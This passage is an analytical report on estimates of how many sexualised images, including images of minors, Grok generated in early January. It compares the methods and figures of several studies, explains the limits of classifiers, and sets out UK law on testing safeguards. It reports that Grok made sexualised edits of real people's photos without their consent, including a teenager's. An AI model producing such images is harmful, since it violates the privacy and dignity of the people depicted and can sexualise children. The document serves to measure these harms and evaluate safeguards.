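The formula for a judge's errors implies that manual review is essential for a category this rare. Without it, even a tool with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, lower than most of the classifiers in UnsafeBench could achieve, would double the count.

A separate study shows how much manual review can change a count like this. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report from the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite classified about 400 of them (2%) as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud then reviewed these by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire.

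Gemini's 2% included young people in any clothing, and 18-year-olds too, so the other 370 or so images were not all mistakes. Applying the 2% to 4.6 million images would wrongly give 92,000 sexualised images of children, while scaling up from the 30 images would give about 7,000.

That is much lower than the center's 23,000. Chance can't explain the difference, since the interval for 30 in 20,000 is only 0.11% to 0.21%. But the two samples overlap by only four days, and the center also counted sexual poses and fluids, whatever the person was wearing.

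The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children could easily be too low. Manual review removes false alarms but can't recover images that the center's tool never flagged. If the tool found 80% of the sexualised images of children, the sample contained about 126 and the estimate should be 29,000. Requiring the person to be "clearly" under 18 also leaves out older teenagers who could pass for adults. The center's researchers took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, and if this meant leaving some images unreviewed, the count may omit some of the worst ones.

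### Why the New York Times found fewer

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images (41%) were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The models were presumably GroundingDINO, which finds objects described in words, and OpenAI's moderation model, because the article links to GroundingDINO and to OpenAI's moderation guide.

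| | Images examined | Dates of these images | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised photorealistic images of anyone | 65% |
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

The center's estimate is 1.2 million higher than the newspaper's. The two extra days it covers explain little of the difference, because Grok made only about 0.2 million images on those days. The newspaper also left out men and boys, which explains more. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same share applies to the center's 3.0 million sexualised images, about 2.4 million showed women, and about 2.3 million of those were made in the nine days the newspaper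 covered.

That leaves a gap of about half a million, which the different definitions could well explain. The center counted any swimwear as sexualised, while OpenAI's moderation model, if that is what the newspaper used, scores whether a picture is sexual and may not flag a woman on a beach in a swimsuit. Conger and colleagues also call their figure conservative, and a minimum of 41% for women is compatible with an estimate of 65% for everyone.

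The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* credits the center with a count of almost two million images of women, which would nearly eliminate the difference between the two estimates. But the center's table of results has no row for women, so the newspaper may have mixed the estimates up.

The samples also cover a short and unusual period. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, so the 65% can't be applied to the rest of the year.

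X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times. X had said the week before that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The Independent quotes Musk as saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Musk's statement doesn't contradict the center's count, which includes images of children in swimwear. The Independent also reports that 29% of the images of children in the sample (about 29 images) were still on X on 15 January.

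### A volume, not a bypass rate

The center had only the finished images, not the prompts, the requests that Grok refused or the original photographs. It says it can't tell how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualised.

Nobody can calculate a bypass rate without knowing how many requests Grok refused. Grok might have received 3 million requests for sexualised pictures and fulfilled them all, or received 10 million and refused 7 million. The bypass rate would be 100% in the first case and 30% in the second, but the center would have counted the same 3 million images. The center's 65% figure is closest to a harmful share among prompts that passed, measured on the requests people happened to make.

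A count of public posts also leaves out the images people made in private. The January restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images that outside researchers could not sample.

Bouchaud's report also covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for an image. When the mention was in a reply, the reply was to someone else's post 97.5% of the time. Common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". In one case, a teenager posted a picture of herself, and Grok put her in a bikini at other users' request. This suggests that many of the images were edits of other people's photographs without permission, but the 97.5% covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions, so it isn't an estimate of how often consent was missing.

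Some later accounts add details that the center's estimate lacks. The summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), which is labelled "AI generated", describes the estimated total of about 3 million images as "non-consensual". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material, which treats the middle of the center's range as a minimum and puts every image into a legal category that the center did not assess.

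The legal category is narrower. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a statement of 8 January by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies illegal images for the police. The charity had found clearly illegal images on the dark web that were allegedly made by Grok, but it had found no Grok images on X that it considered clearly illegal. Some of the 23,000 may still be illegal, and the charity may not have seen them.

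X holds the missing data, and outsiders have trouble getting it. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into such images. Regulators have more power, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has used its formal powers to collect information from X about how the company assessed risks and handled user reports. In October 2026, Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had broken the law.

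### What the law allows researchers to test

Researchers can't treat child sexual abuse material like the other categories in a benchmark. In Britain, the law against indecent images of children covers realistic generated pictures as well as photographs, and a separate offence covers drawings and cartoons. So a team can't build a labelled collection, show it to raters, or publish it for others to check the labels. It also can't measure a bypass rate in the usual way, because every success would create an illegal image.

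The companies face the same problem. According to a UK government policy paper, they are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether a model can produce such material. As a result, they can't find out when their safeguards fail.

Researchers can measure a classifier's false-positive rate with lawful pictures, such as family holiday photographs and adult pornography, but they would need illegal images to measure its true-positive rate. A developer can therefore show that a classifier rarely raises false alarms without knowing how many illegal images it misses.

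Researchers can partly solve this problem by testing a classifier on lawful images, using pictures of adults to test whether it recognises sexual content and ordinary portraits to test whether it recognises children. If it succeeds 90% of the time on each test and the errors are unrelated, it should catch 81% of sexualised images of children. But a classifier that learned to estimate age from school portraits may do worse on a generated body in a sexual pose, and researchers can't measure how much worse using lawful images. Matching images against a list of digital fingerprints finds only copies of known images, so it misses newly generated ones.

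Researchers would do better to send the classifier to an organisation that can lawfully hold the images. The Internet Watch Foundation is one of the few bodies in the world licensed to search for such images, according to a report carried by MyJoyOnline. Its *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that its staff assess whether each image meets the threshold for criminal classification. Such an organisation could run the classifier and return only the counts. If the classifier flagged 870 of 1,000 illegal images, its developers would learn that its true-positive rate was 87% without seeing any of the images.

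Testing a generator raises a further difficulty. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a program made or adapted to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The defences cover preventing and investigating crime, the security services and Ofcom, but don't mention academic research. A researcher who adapted an open model to see how easily it could produce this material would have to prove that one of these defences applied. In August 2026 the published text marked the offence as not yet in force.

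Under the Act, ministers can also permit organisations to possess such generators for purposes like testing what they can do, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers. A tester with this permission could record refusals as well as images, and so measure the bypass rate, which the center could not do.
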